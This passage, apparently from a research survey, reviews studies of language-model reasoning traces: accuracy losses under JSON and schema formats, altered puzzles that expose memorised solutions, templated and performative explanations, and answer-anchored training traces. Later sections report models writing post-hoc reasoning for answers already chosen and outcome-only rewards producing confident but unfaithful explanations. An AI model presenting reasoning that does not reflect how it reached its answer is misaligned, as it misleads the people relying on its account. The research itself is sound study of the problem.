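| Prompt | Plain text | Function calling | JSON mode | Structured Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 95.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Three worked examples | 92.7 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 65.9 |

The GSM8K schema that Castillo prints puts the reasoning before the answer. If the Shuffled Objects schema does too, the order of the fields can't explain the gap under Structured Outputs. Castillo tried several prompt changes, but none closed the gap. The worked examples, which were meant to help, lowered the Structured Outputs score by 24 points. Castillo concludes that Tam and colleagues may have been right about some tasks, even though they hadn't tested the claim properly, and advises developers to test both formats on their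 own task.

Castillo had tested the order of fields separately in *Structured outputs* (2024). GPT-4o answered reasoning questions from LiveBench, a general benchmark, using two schemas with the same two fields in opposite orders. The program rejected any reply whose fields were in the wrong order and tried again, making at most three attempts in total. Over three runs, accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first.

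The confidence intervals overlap (35 to 58% and 23 to 45%), but both schemas were tested on the same questions, and comparing them question by question gives a p-value below 0.01. At least some of the questions also included an instruction to think step by step and then answer, which the answer-first schema made impossible to follow. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the order effects in free text.

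### A long schema with the answer last

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested whether JSON hurts reasoning even when the answer comes last. The main experiment used 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the most difficult level of a set of competition problems. A short free-form prompt asked the model to think step by step. The JSON prompt ran to 1,774 characters and asked for seven main fields:

- the problem restated and classified
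- the known values
- the unknown values
- the approach, including likely pitfalls
- the steps, each with a description, its inputs, a result and a check
- an overall verification
- the final answer

A long prompt might lower accuracy regardless of format. To control for this, Fan wrote a third prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose under plain headings. This prompt is 1,280 characters long, somewhat shorter than the JSON prompt, so it matches the JSON prompt more closely in content than in length.

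| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet lost almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points, about 9 because of the detailed instructions and the other 19 because of the format. Haiku appears to have lost 8 points to the instructions and 28 to the format. On the much easier GSM8K, JSON changed each model's accuracy by at most 4 points.

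The final answer was the last field, so the reasoning came first in these replies. Early answers therefore can't be the only way that JSON lowers accuracy. Fan also classified 81 cases in which a model had solved a problem in free form and failed in JSON. Only 6 were premature answers. Of the rest, 30 had missing reasoning, 22 had arithmetic errors, 21 took a wrong approach and 2 made no sense. A model can settle on an answer without writing it down, so there may have been more early commitments, but the text gives little sign of them.

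### How much of the loss was truncation

Haiku's loss came mostly from the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies ran out of room, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. Fan repeated the test with higher limits:

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5 |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7 |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0 |

The higher limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points lost, or 87%. Haiku's 84.0% in JSON was higher than the 80.7% it had scored in detailed prose, so the 28-point difference in the earlier comparison is poor evidence of a format effect.

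Fan reports that no replies failed to parse, even though half of them were incomplete. When the scoring program couldn't read a final answer from the JSON, it took the last number in the reply. That rule nearly always returns a number, just as a last-number parser reads 48 from the truncated pens trace. Fan's error categories also don't include truncation, so many of the 20 replies in which Haiku supposedly omitted reasoning had probably been cut off at the limit.

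GPT-4o-mini needs another explanation. None of its replies reached the limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens only moved its score from 34% to 36%. Fan proposes "capacity competition", in which keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names interferes with the maths. Nobody looked inside the model to check this, but an experiment with smaller schemas fits the idea that the amount of structure matters:

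| Model | Free-form | Answer only | Reasoning, answer | Approach, steps, answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With a reasoning field followed by an answer field, all three models did about as well as in free form. When the schema had only an answer field, GPT-4o fell to 17% because it had nowhere to reason. The other two models' scores barely dropped with that schema. Fan didn't enforce the schema, so those two models may have written some reasoning outside the JSON.

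The worst result came from forced function calling, where GPT-4o-mini scored 10%, compared with 60% in free form, 51% in JSON mode and 34% with the full schema in the same set of tests. The model wrote only the function's inputs, with no reasoning before them. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so in 8 of 100 replies and scored 57%. Fan doesn't give the order of the function's fields, so the 10% could reflect a lack of room to reason, a field order that put the answer first, or both.

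Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain. In the schema experiment it scored 93% with the full schema, but later reruns gave 60% and 63%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic ran the model. Even if that is right, the change hurt only the replies with the full schema, so Sonnet wasn't reliably immune to the schema's effects.

### The prompt or the decoder

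Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They define the format tax as accuracy in free form minus accuracy in the required format. They mainly wanted to know whether the tax comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it by constrained decoding.

On six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, the loss appeared with the prompt alone. This helps explain why Kurt found no harm on GSM8K and the letter task, where the comparison did not measure the loss caused by the prompt.

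Enforcement occasionally does great damage. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when the software enforced XML. The model produced valid XML but filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. Schall and de Melo report in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that constrained decoding often hurts instruction-tuned models on text-generation tasks, though it often helps models without that tuning.

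The schemas that Lee and colleagues print for XML, Markdown and LaTeX all put the reasoning before the answer, so order doesn't explain this drop in accuracy either. It more likely happens because models reason less when they have to fill in a format. Structured replies were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of pairs, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, whether the reply got shorter or longer.

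A format can also put the reasoning and the answer in a better order. One of the models, Nemotron 3 Nano, tended to open its free-form replies to logic puzzles with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues. JSON made it reason first, and its accuracy rose.

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, which seems to contradict Fan's loss of 36 points. Differences between their schemas explain most of the discrepancy. The schemas printed in Lee's paper have a single reasoning field and an answer field, and Fan also found no loss for Haiku with a schema like that.

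The parser also affected these results, this time lowering the scores of structured replies. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with fixed rules, which rejected "10%" when the reference was "10" and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when it was "3,5,7". These rules missed a correct answer in 3.3% of free-form replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies. When a grader model scored the replies instead, the average loss from structured output on this benchmark fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the measured loss had come from the scoring rules.

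### No causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, came to a much milder conclusion about GPT-4o, finding no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks. Each structured reply had a reasoning part and an answer part. For each combination, they tested whether changing the format changed which questions the model got right, and pooled the results over several versions of the system prompt.

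Yuan and colleagues made 24 comparisons (eight tasks times three formats) but counted each one twice, once at a significance threshold of 0.05 and once at 0.1. Format had a significant effect in two comparisons at 0.05 and three at 0.1. Chance alone would produce about one at 0.05 and two or three at 0.1. The effects also went in both directions. JSON lowered accuracy on object tracking from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy on the letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

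A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that format has no effect. On a set of questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25.0% in plain text and 33.0% in JSON, but this was counted as no effect because the p-value was 0.179. Several other tasks were easy for GPT-4o. It scored about 95% on GSM8K in every format, which leaves little room for a difference.

The finding is still compatible with Fan's. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o lost no points with a two-part schema but lost 14 with the full one. Yuan and colleagues also found effects more often in small models, in 7 of 24 scenarios.

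### Reasoning first and formatting later

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Tam and colleagues had already found that their two-step method scored nearly the same as answering in plain language for most models. Fan separated the steps within a single reply by telling the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free form, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. The two models recovered 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, respectively.

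Some of this recovery probably came from the shorter JSON schema, which had three main fields instead of seven. Haiku did just as well with a similar short schema and no separate reasoning phase. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with the short schema alone, so reasoning first probably helped it.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the same formats. One call to the model produced a free-form answer, and a second call converted it to the required format. This method was significantly more accurate than a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2, but it used about twice as many tokens.

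A thinking section has much the same effect within one call. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 8 points on MATH-500 relative to free-form replies. With thinking on, it gained 1 point over free-form replies that also had thinking. Across the six models, thinking improved 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It didn't remove the loss in writing quality that came with LaTeX.

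Thinking may also help stronger models on hard problems. On 133 problems from AIME, a maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in Fan's JSON format. With extended thinking on, it solved 94.7% in JSON. Each gap is only a few problems, and neither is statistically significant.

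## Reasoning as a filled-in template: familiar puzzles with changed details

Suppose the pens in the earlier example still come in packs of 12 but now cost 3 dollars each instead of 3 dollars a pack. Sixty pens now cost 180 dollars, and there is no need to divide by 12. A model that applies a stock solution for pack problems may still write "60 ÷ 12 = 5 packs, and 5 × 3 = 15", which copies every number from the question correctly but gives the wrong answer.

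Changing a detail in a familiar puzzle can test whether a model's reasoning is a filled-in template. The earlier example contained no working, but a template can also contain a full calculation that belongs to a different question. Changing 60 pens to 72 would reveal little, because the stock solution works for any number of pens. The tester has to change a detail so that the puzzle requires different reasoning, then check whether the reasoning changes or only the inserted words do. Other tests replace or scramble a finished trace, but in this one the model writes its own.

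### The altered puzzles of PHANTOM RECALL

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 25 riddles and logic puzzles. They collected well-known puzzles from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and brainteaser collections, and edited others that ChatGPT had written. They then wrote 149 variants by hand, changing a number, a rule or some other detail so that the original answer became wrong. Many variants are easier than the originals. In one water-jug puzzle, a jug already holds the 4 litres the solver needs, so the correct answer is zero pours. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently gives a memorized solution that no longer fits the puzzle.

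| Model | Variants solved, out of 149 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3 |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5 |
| InternLM | 40 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1 |

Human evaluators scored the six commercial models, and a grader model scored the five open ones, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but give no figure, so the exact size of the drop is unknown.

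They also compared a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from each company. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the counts were 37 and 25, a gap that could be due to chance. Because each pair consists of two different models, thinking may not be the only reason for the gains.

The open models gained 5 to 10 points with a stricter prompt, but most of their errors remained. The prompt included instructions to read the problem twice, use no memorized solutions, make no assumptions and check the answer against the question.

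### Three ants and three rooms

One of the original puzzles has three ants at the corners of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the solver has to find the probability that two of them collide. With two choices per ant, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, so

P(collision) = 1 − 2/8 = 3/4

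In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and the probability of a collision is 0. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave the original puzzle's solution and answered 3/4. One trace began by wrongly assuming that each ant flips a fair coin to choose its direction. Its later steps are correct for the original puzzle, so a step-by-step scorer that overlooked the opening would find no errors.

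The variant is oddly worded, since nobody can randomly pick a fixed direction. One of the three replies explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That model had detected the changed detail and treated it as a mistake, as a human reader might. Someone who sees only the wrong answer can't tell whether the model did this or recalled the familiar answer without detecting the change.

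Another variant gives clearer evidence. A condemned man has to choose between a room with a fire, a room with armed shooters and a room of hungry lions. In the usual version, the lions haven't eaten for years, so they are dead and their room is safe. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days and the fire is in a fireplace, which makes the first room safest. All three models put the new number into the old solution. They chose the lions' room and argued that the lions would be dead or too weak to be a threat after three days without food. That isn't long enough to kill a lion, and no reading of the question makes the argument work.

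### How the researchers annotated the traces

To locate the errors, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 50 traces, ten from each of the open models. They treated each sentence as a step, identified its premise and conclusion, and put it in one of five categories:

- **Logically sound step:** a correct premise leads to a correct conclusion.
- **Deductive failure:** a correct premise leads to a wrong conclusion.
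- **Compounded failure:** both the premise and the conclusion are wrong.
- **Fortuitous correctness:** a wrong premise happens to lead to a correct conclusion.
- **Declarative statement:** the sentence repeats a clue or an earlier finding and concludes nothing.

The annotators also recorded the type of error, such as misrepresenting the puzzle's facts or carrying forward an earlier mistake. Any two of the three annotators agreed on about 90% of labels. The researchers used GPT-4o to automate the labeling, but its labels matched the human ones only 71% of the time.

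Depending on the model, 46 to 51% of the steps were logically sound, 17 to 19% only restated something, and roughly 25 to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. A trace with a wrong answer can therefore consist mostly of acceptable sentences. In the ants trace, the coin flip would count as misrepresenting the facts, and the steps that depend on it would be wrong as a result.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that phantom recall and over-elaboration dominate the errors, but their annotation doesn't measure how common recall was, because none of the categories records whether a step came from a memorized solution. The best evidence for recall is in individual traces like the one about the lions.

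The commercial models in the study date from October 2024 to May 2025, so newer models may score much higher. The variants are now public, so newer models could have memorized them too, and a fair retest would need new ones. The car wash question suggests that the weakness lasted into early 2026, since "walk" is the usual answer for a destination 100 metres away.

### Stock explanations in older systems

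Fixed patterns were already a problem in datasets of explanations written by people. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, paid online workers to explain the labels in a large set of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label indicates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Some workers just copied both sentences into a frame:

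- **Entailment:** "[premise] implies [hypothesis]"
- **Neutral:** "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]"
- **Contradiction:** "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]"

The researchers found that 11% of the explanations were nearly identical to one of these templates and collected new ones to replace them. A network given only the explanation, without the two sentences, still predicted the label with 96.8% accuracy.

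Explanations were still harder to guess than labels. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right by relying on telltale words, but it got only about 7 of 100 explanations right. Asking for an explanation can therefore reveal guessing that can't be seen from label accuracy alone.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, then used the templates to make a model contradict itself. The model had learned from e-SNLI to write an explanation and choose a label from it. Their method had three steps:

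1. They turned one of the model's explanations into an inconsistent one, either by deleting "not" or by switching templates. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep."
2. A second model, trained to work backwards from explanations, wrote a new hypothesis that might lead to the inconsistent explanation.
3. They gave the new hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it wrote exactly that explanation.

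A search that started from 9,824 test items found 540 distinct pairs of inconsistent explanations, an estimated 443 of which came from realistic sentences. In one example, the premise describes a man snowboarding. Given the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" and chose entailment. Given the hypothesis that he is outside, it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" and chose contradiction.

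Such contradictions were hard to find without the search method, and three attempts by hand failed. They don't mean that the explanations were post-hoc, because this model chose its label from the explanation alone. The false statement about snowboarding produced the wrong label, which shows that a template can determine the answer and still be bad reasoning.

Rajagopal, Khetan and colleagues (2021), in *Template Filling for Controllable Commonsense Reasoning*, deliberately gave models templates to fill in, such as "{person_at_location} has a {higher/lower} risk of {disease} because {reason}". The researchers analysed 100 outputs that had little overlap with the reference answers and classed 53% as generic explanations, which only repeat what the rest of the sentence already conveys. For example, a model wrote that people with heart disease have chest pain "because of the strain on the heart".

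The 53% is a share of only the low-scoring outputs. Another 17% of the low-scoring outputs were correct, and in a separate evaluation, human judges rated about 69% of outputs correct. In the heart disease example, the model filled the template's slot for a reason with a phrase of the right kind that explained nothing.

### Templates as a normal part of reasoning

People also solve familiar problems by following a set method. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Mind*, argue that such patterns are what allow language models to learn to reason. They divide an answer into template tokens, which stay much the same for every problem of a given type, and content tokens, which vary. One of their examples is an old Chinese puzzle about a group of chickens and rabbits, in which the solver has to work out how many there are of each from the number of heads and legs. The template sets up and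 solves two equations:

x + y = number of heads

2x + 4y = number of legs

The numbers and the objects are content, so the same template works for an exam with two kinds of question worth different marks.

The argument rests on how much a model would have to learn without templates. A vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ possible five-token sequences, while GPT-3 had only about 10¹¹ parameters and a similar number of training tokens. If each template token depends only on the template tokens before it, the model doesn't have to learn a separate continuation for every combination of names and numbers. The amount it has to learn then grows roughly in proportion to the number of templates times the length of the answer. Templates can also nest, so a model can combine methods it learned from different examples.

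To look for this structure in real models, Yang and colleagues tested them on joining the last letters of several words. They swapped the words and measured how much each model's next-token predictions changed at each position. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, the changes were smaller at template positions than at content positions, by enough to separate the two perfectly. Models with better separation generally reasoned better, but OPT-30B also separated the two perfectly and had zero accuracy.

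This independence from content may also explain phantom recall. If the template stays the same whatever the content, it will stay the same even when a changed detail calls for a different method. *Parrot Mind* avoids this problem by definition, because it counts words that determine the operation as part of the template. In a problem about someone's age, for example, "in 10 years" calls for addition, so only the 10 is content. On this account, the models in the ants puzzle treated "clockwise" as a detail to insert, when they should have switched to a different template.

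Some evidence links templates to higher accuracy. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the template consists of quantities from the question, an operation on them, the result and an answer line, as in "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5." The researchers gave models GSM8K problems with worked examples from either GSM8K or other tasks, and counted how often the output followed the template. In five models, the correlation between that count and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92.

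The correlation doesn't prove that following the template caused the higher accuracy, because worked examples that suit the problem badly, such as sports examples for maths problems, could lower both. Each model must have been tested with few prompts, since the correlation of 0.75 was not statistically significant. Because the answers were extracted with regular expressions, a reply without the usual answer line may have been marked wrong even if its reasoning was right.

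These results are compatible with PHANTOM RECALL. The template in this study requires an operation and a result, so a model that follows it has to write out a calculation, and the template-filled pens trace contains none. The maths problems also weren't altered to make a familiar method fail. A template helps when its method fits the question and the model applies it to the question's own details, but it takes the place of reasoning when the model doesn't check that the method fits or gives a restatement instead of a reason.

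### Imitated traces and "pseudo reasoning paths"

Models can also learn to imitate the form of reasoning from other models' traces. In vision-language models, which take both images and text, *SFT or RL?* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example outputs, with reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for its own attempts. Fine-tuning on traces from expert models taught the reasoning format but also produced "pseudo reasoning paths", which resemble real reasoning but often contain long, hesitant, uninformative or incorrect steps. This imitation made later reinforcement learning less effective.

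Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) argues that when rewards depend only on the final outcome, a vision-language model can learn to write longer or more confident explanations without making better use of the image. It proposes training the model on faithful traces before reinforcement learning. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because imitating good traces could teach a model something different from imitating bad ones.

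### PatternEval and what accuracy leaves out

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, introduce PatternEval, a benchmark that scores the form of a reply separately from its answer. It has 2,415 questions about images. The researchers tested 25 models with thinking on and off, and scored only the visible reply. One grader model checked the answer, and another, which could see the image, looked for four kinds of failure:

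- **Chain-of-thought leakage:** draft reasoning, self-correction or commentary on the process appears in the final reply.
- **Response repetition:** the reply needlessly repeats a sentence, idea or conclusion.
- **Logical contradiction:** the reply contains two claims that can't both be true and doesn't resolve the conflict.
- **Performative reasoning:** the reply presents an analysis that does nothing to support its answer.

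Performative reasoning is the closest of these to template-filled reasoning. In one example, the user asks which button submits a form. The reply recommends considering the layout, the meaning of the buttons and the path of operation, then picks the lower-right button without mentioning its text, colour or icon. A direct answer with no analysis would not count as performative reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested several candidate graders on 2,500 replies that people had labelled. F1 scores were 90 to 95% for leakage and 82 to 88% for repetition, but only 56 to 63% for contradiction and 42 to 65% for performative reasoning. The rates for performative reasoning are therefore rough estimates, and graders can reward empty phrases.

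The table gives results for four of the models, in percent. A reply can have more than one failure.

| Model | Thinking | Correct answers | Any failure | Repetition | Performative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 59.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 74.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 61.1 | 22.1 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 67.7 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
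| Kimi K2.6 | Off | 66.5 | 49.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | On | 73.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Off | 30.7 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | On | 44.4 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 |

With thinking off, Kimi K2.6 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but gave about ten times as many flawed replies. An accuracy score would rank Kimi higher and would not show the difference in flawed replies.

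Performative reasoning was rare in the three stronger models and common in GPT-5 Nano. Some of it may go uncounted, because empty reasoning inside a leaked draft is scored only as leakage. The rates don't apply to everyday use, since Wang and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke these failures.

Replies with correct answers often had failures too, especially when they were long. In the longest sixth of replies, about 56% of those with correct answers had at least one failure with thinking off, and about 22% did with thinking on. Wang and colleagues don't break these figures down by label, so the share of correct answers with performative reasoning is unknown.

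Training only for correct answers can make a model's replies worse. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B this way, its accuracy with thinking off rose from 45.7% to 48.1%, but the share of flawed replies rose from 44.2% to 51.6%. Repetition rose from 33.0% to 43.8%, while performative reasoning hardly changed, from 20.1% to 21.0%.

They then repeated the training with a small penalty for the four failures. The penalty could subtract at most 0.1 from the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Flawed replies fell to 38.5% and performative reasoning to 15.6%, while accuracy was 47.3%. On ten other benchmarks, average accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with the reward for correct answers alone, but the drop was only 0.7 points for a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may depend on some of its wordy, self-correcting text to reach the right answer,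 in which case the penalty removes useful working along with the filler.

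## Reasoning written for an answer already chosen

In one car wash reply, a reader could see that the answer, "Walk", came before the reasoning. It is harder to tell that a model chose its answer early when the steps come before the answer. Developers sometimes deliberately produce traces whose steps were written for an answer already chosen, to use as training data, and models also seem to produce them unprompted.

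### Training data written from known answers

Developers have models write reasoning for known answers because they often have plenty of questions with good answers but few written solutions. The idea goes back to *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which works in a loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and tries to solve many problems step by step.
2. For each problem it got wrong, it receives the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there.
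3. The researchers train the model on the successful reasoning from both steps, then start again.

Without the second step, the model would train only on problems it could already solve. The method improved results on symbolic and natural-language reasoning, but it had no good way to filter out bad reasoning. On yes-or-no questions, a model often guesses right, and the loop keeps a poor explanation because its answer is correct.

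Peng and colleagues studied a version in which the model is given the answer to every question. The traces then come from P(R | Q, A), but a model trained on them has to generate its own from P(R | Q). In the pens example, a model given the answer 15 doesn't need to work out whether the 3 dollars is the price of a pen or of a pack, because only one reading leads to 15. A model trained on its trace is shown the right reading without the reasoning needed to choose it.

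### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues measure how strongly a trace depends on the answer in three ways, which they call forms of anchoring.

**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace. It leaves out common words and words that are already in the question:

lexical anchoring = Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) ÷ Σ idf(w) × count of w in A

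The sums run over the remaining words w in the answer. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words.

**Trajectory anchoring** is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely:

trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

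If two continuations are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer makes one of them certain, the entropy drops to 0, and that token adds 1 bit to the total.

**Probabilistic anchoring** is the extent to which the trace makes the answer easier to predict. With ℓ as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] ÷ −ℓ(A | Q), limited to the range from 0 to 1

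If ℓ is −2 with the question alone and −0.5 with the trace added, the score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

A high probabilistic score isn't a fault in itself. The well-formed pens trace makes "15" almost certain, as any complete solution should, and the same increase in log-probability counts in a step's favour under some measures of utility. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning will predict the answer to some extent, so they treat only a disproportionately high score as a warning. The measure suits their data better than school maths because their answers are whole chatbot replies, and a trace can support a reply without containing most of its content.

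### Telling the model to hide the answer

For the main test, Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write a reference reply to each. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote traces leading from each query to its reply. The researchers scored 5,000 traces for each method.

With the plain method, the model only has to write reasoning that connects the two. Peng and colleagues also tried telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, in a mild and a threatening version, and they tried a method of their own in which the model first writes a skeleton of the reasoning. The table gives their rescaled scores, where lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

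| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, threatening version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the trace's word overlap with the answer but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%, meaning the answer had more influence on each token. A developer who checked only for leaked words would think the instruction had worked. Probabilistic anchoring fell a little, so only the trajectory measure supports the claim that the instruction increases dependence on the answer.

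Peng and colleagues explain the increase with ironic process theory, an idea from psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model that must not reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of it at every token. This is an analogy. The experiment measured how predictable the tokens were and did not look for this checking inside the model.

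### Writing a skeleton first

In the skeleton method, the model starts with a list of abstract steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out any values ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). A skeleton for the pens question might be:

- **Planning:** find out how many packs the buyer needs
- **Inference:** divide the number of pens by the pack size
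- **Inference:** multiply the result by the price of a pack

The model then writes the full trace R with the skeleton S as a guide. It samples S from P(S | Q, A) and R from P(R | S, Q, A), so it sees the answer at both stages. Even so, all three kinds of anchoring fell by 22 to 30%. The share of traces that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%.

Models often left out tags or included results in the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also trained a teacher model to write in this format and used its traces.

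To test whether less anchored traces make better training data, Peng and colleagues generated traces for 100,000 queries and trained four models on them. On four benchmarks of chat and instruction following, all four models scored highest with the trained teacher's traces. They report gains of up to 10 points over the hide-the-answer methods, including gains that large on the AIME 2025 maths problems, which are unlike the training data. They also tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

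| Training data | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Plain request | 33.3 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Hide the answer, threatening version | 33.3 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 |
| Skeleton first | 40.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| Skeleton first, trained teacher | 44.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

All but one of the trained models did worse than the same model without the training. On AIME, the skeleton method only made the drop in scores smaller. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between P(R | Q, A) and P(R | Q), but they note that the training data had little competition maths, so training on any traces for these queries might have lowered the AIME scores.

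A comparison with ordinary traces, written without the answer, would help separate these causes. Peng and colleagues report such a comparison on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, using 16,000 queries. Ordinary traces led to a score of 45.2 and plain answer-visible traces to 44.0, so the mismatch seems to have lowered the score only slightly on this benchmark. The skeleton method reached 48.2, and 55.1 with the trained teacher. Ordinary traces have no mismatch, so a method that beats them must do more than reduce it. The planning itself may be useful, or the reference replies may be better than those paired with the ordinary traces.

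### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

In everyday use nobody shows the model the answer, but the model may work one out while reading the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in the activations of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes at each token to represent the text so far.

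The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of things. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the colon, before it had written anything.

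They then built a probe, a simple calculation that predicts the answer from the activations. From 500 training questions per task, they computed

w = average activation before a "yes" − average activation before a "no"

For each of 500 new questions, they scored how closely the activation pointed in the direction of w. They report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" gets a higher score than a random one it answers "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

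Cox and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers depended on the written reasoning. They compared accuracy with and without the reasoning. Then they took 50 correct replies from each model on each task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. Each range in the table covers the five models.

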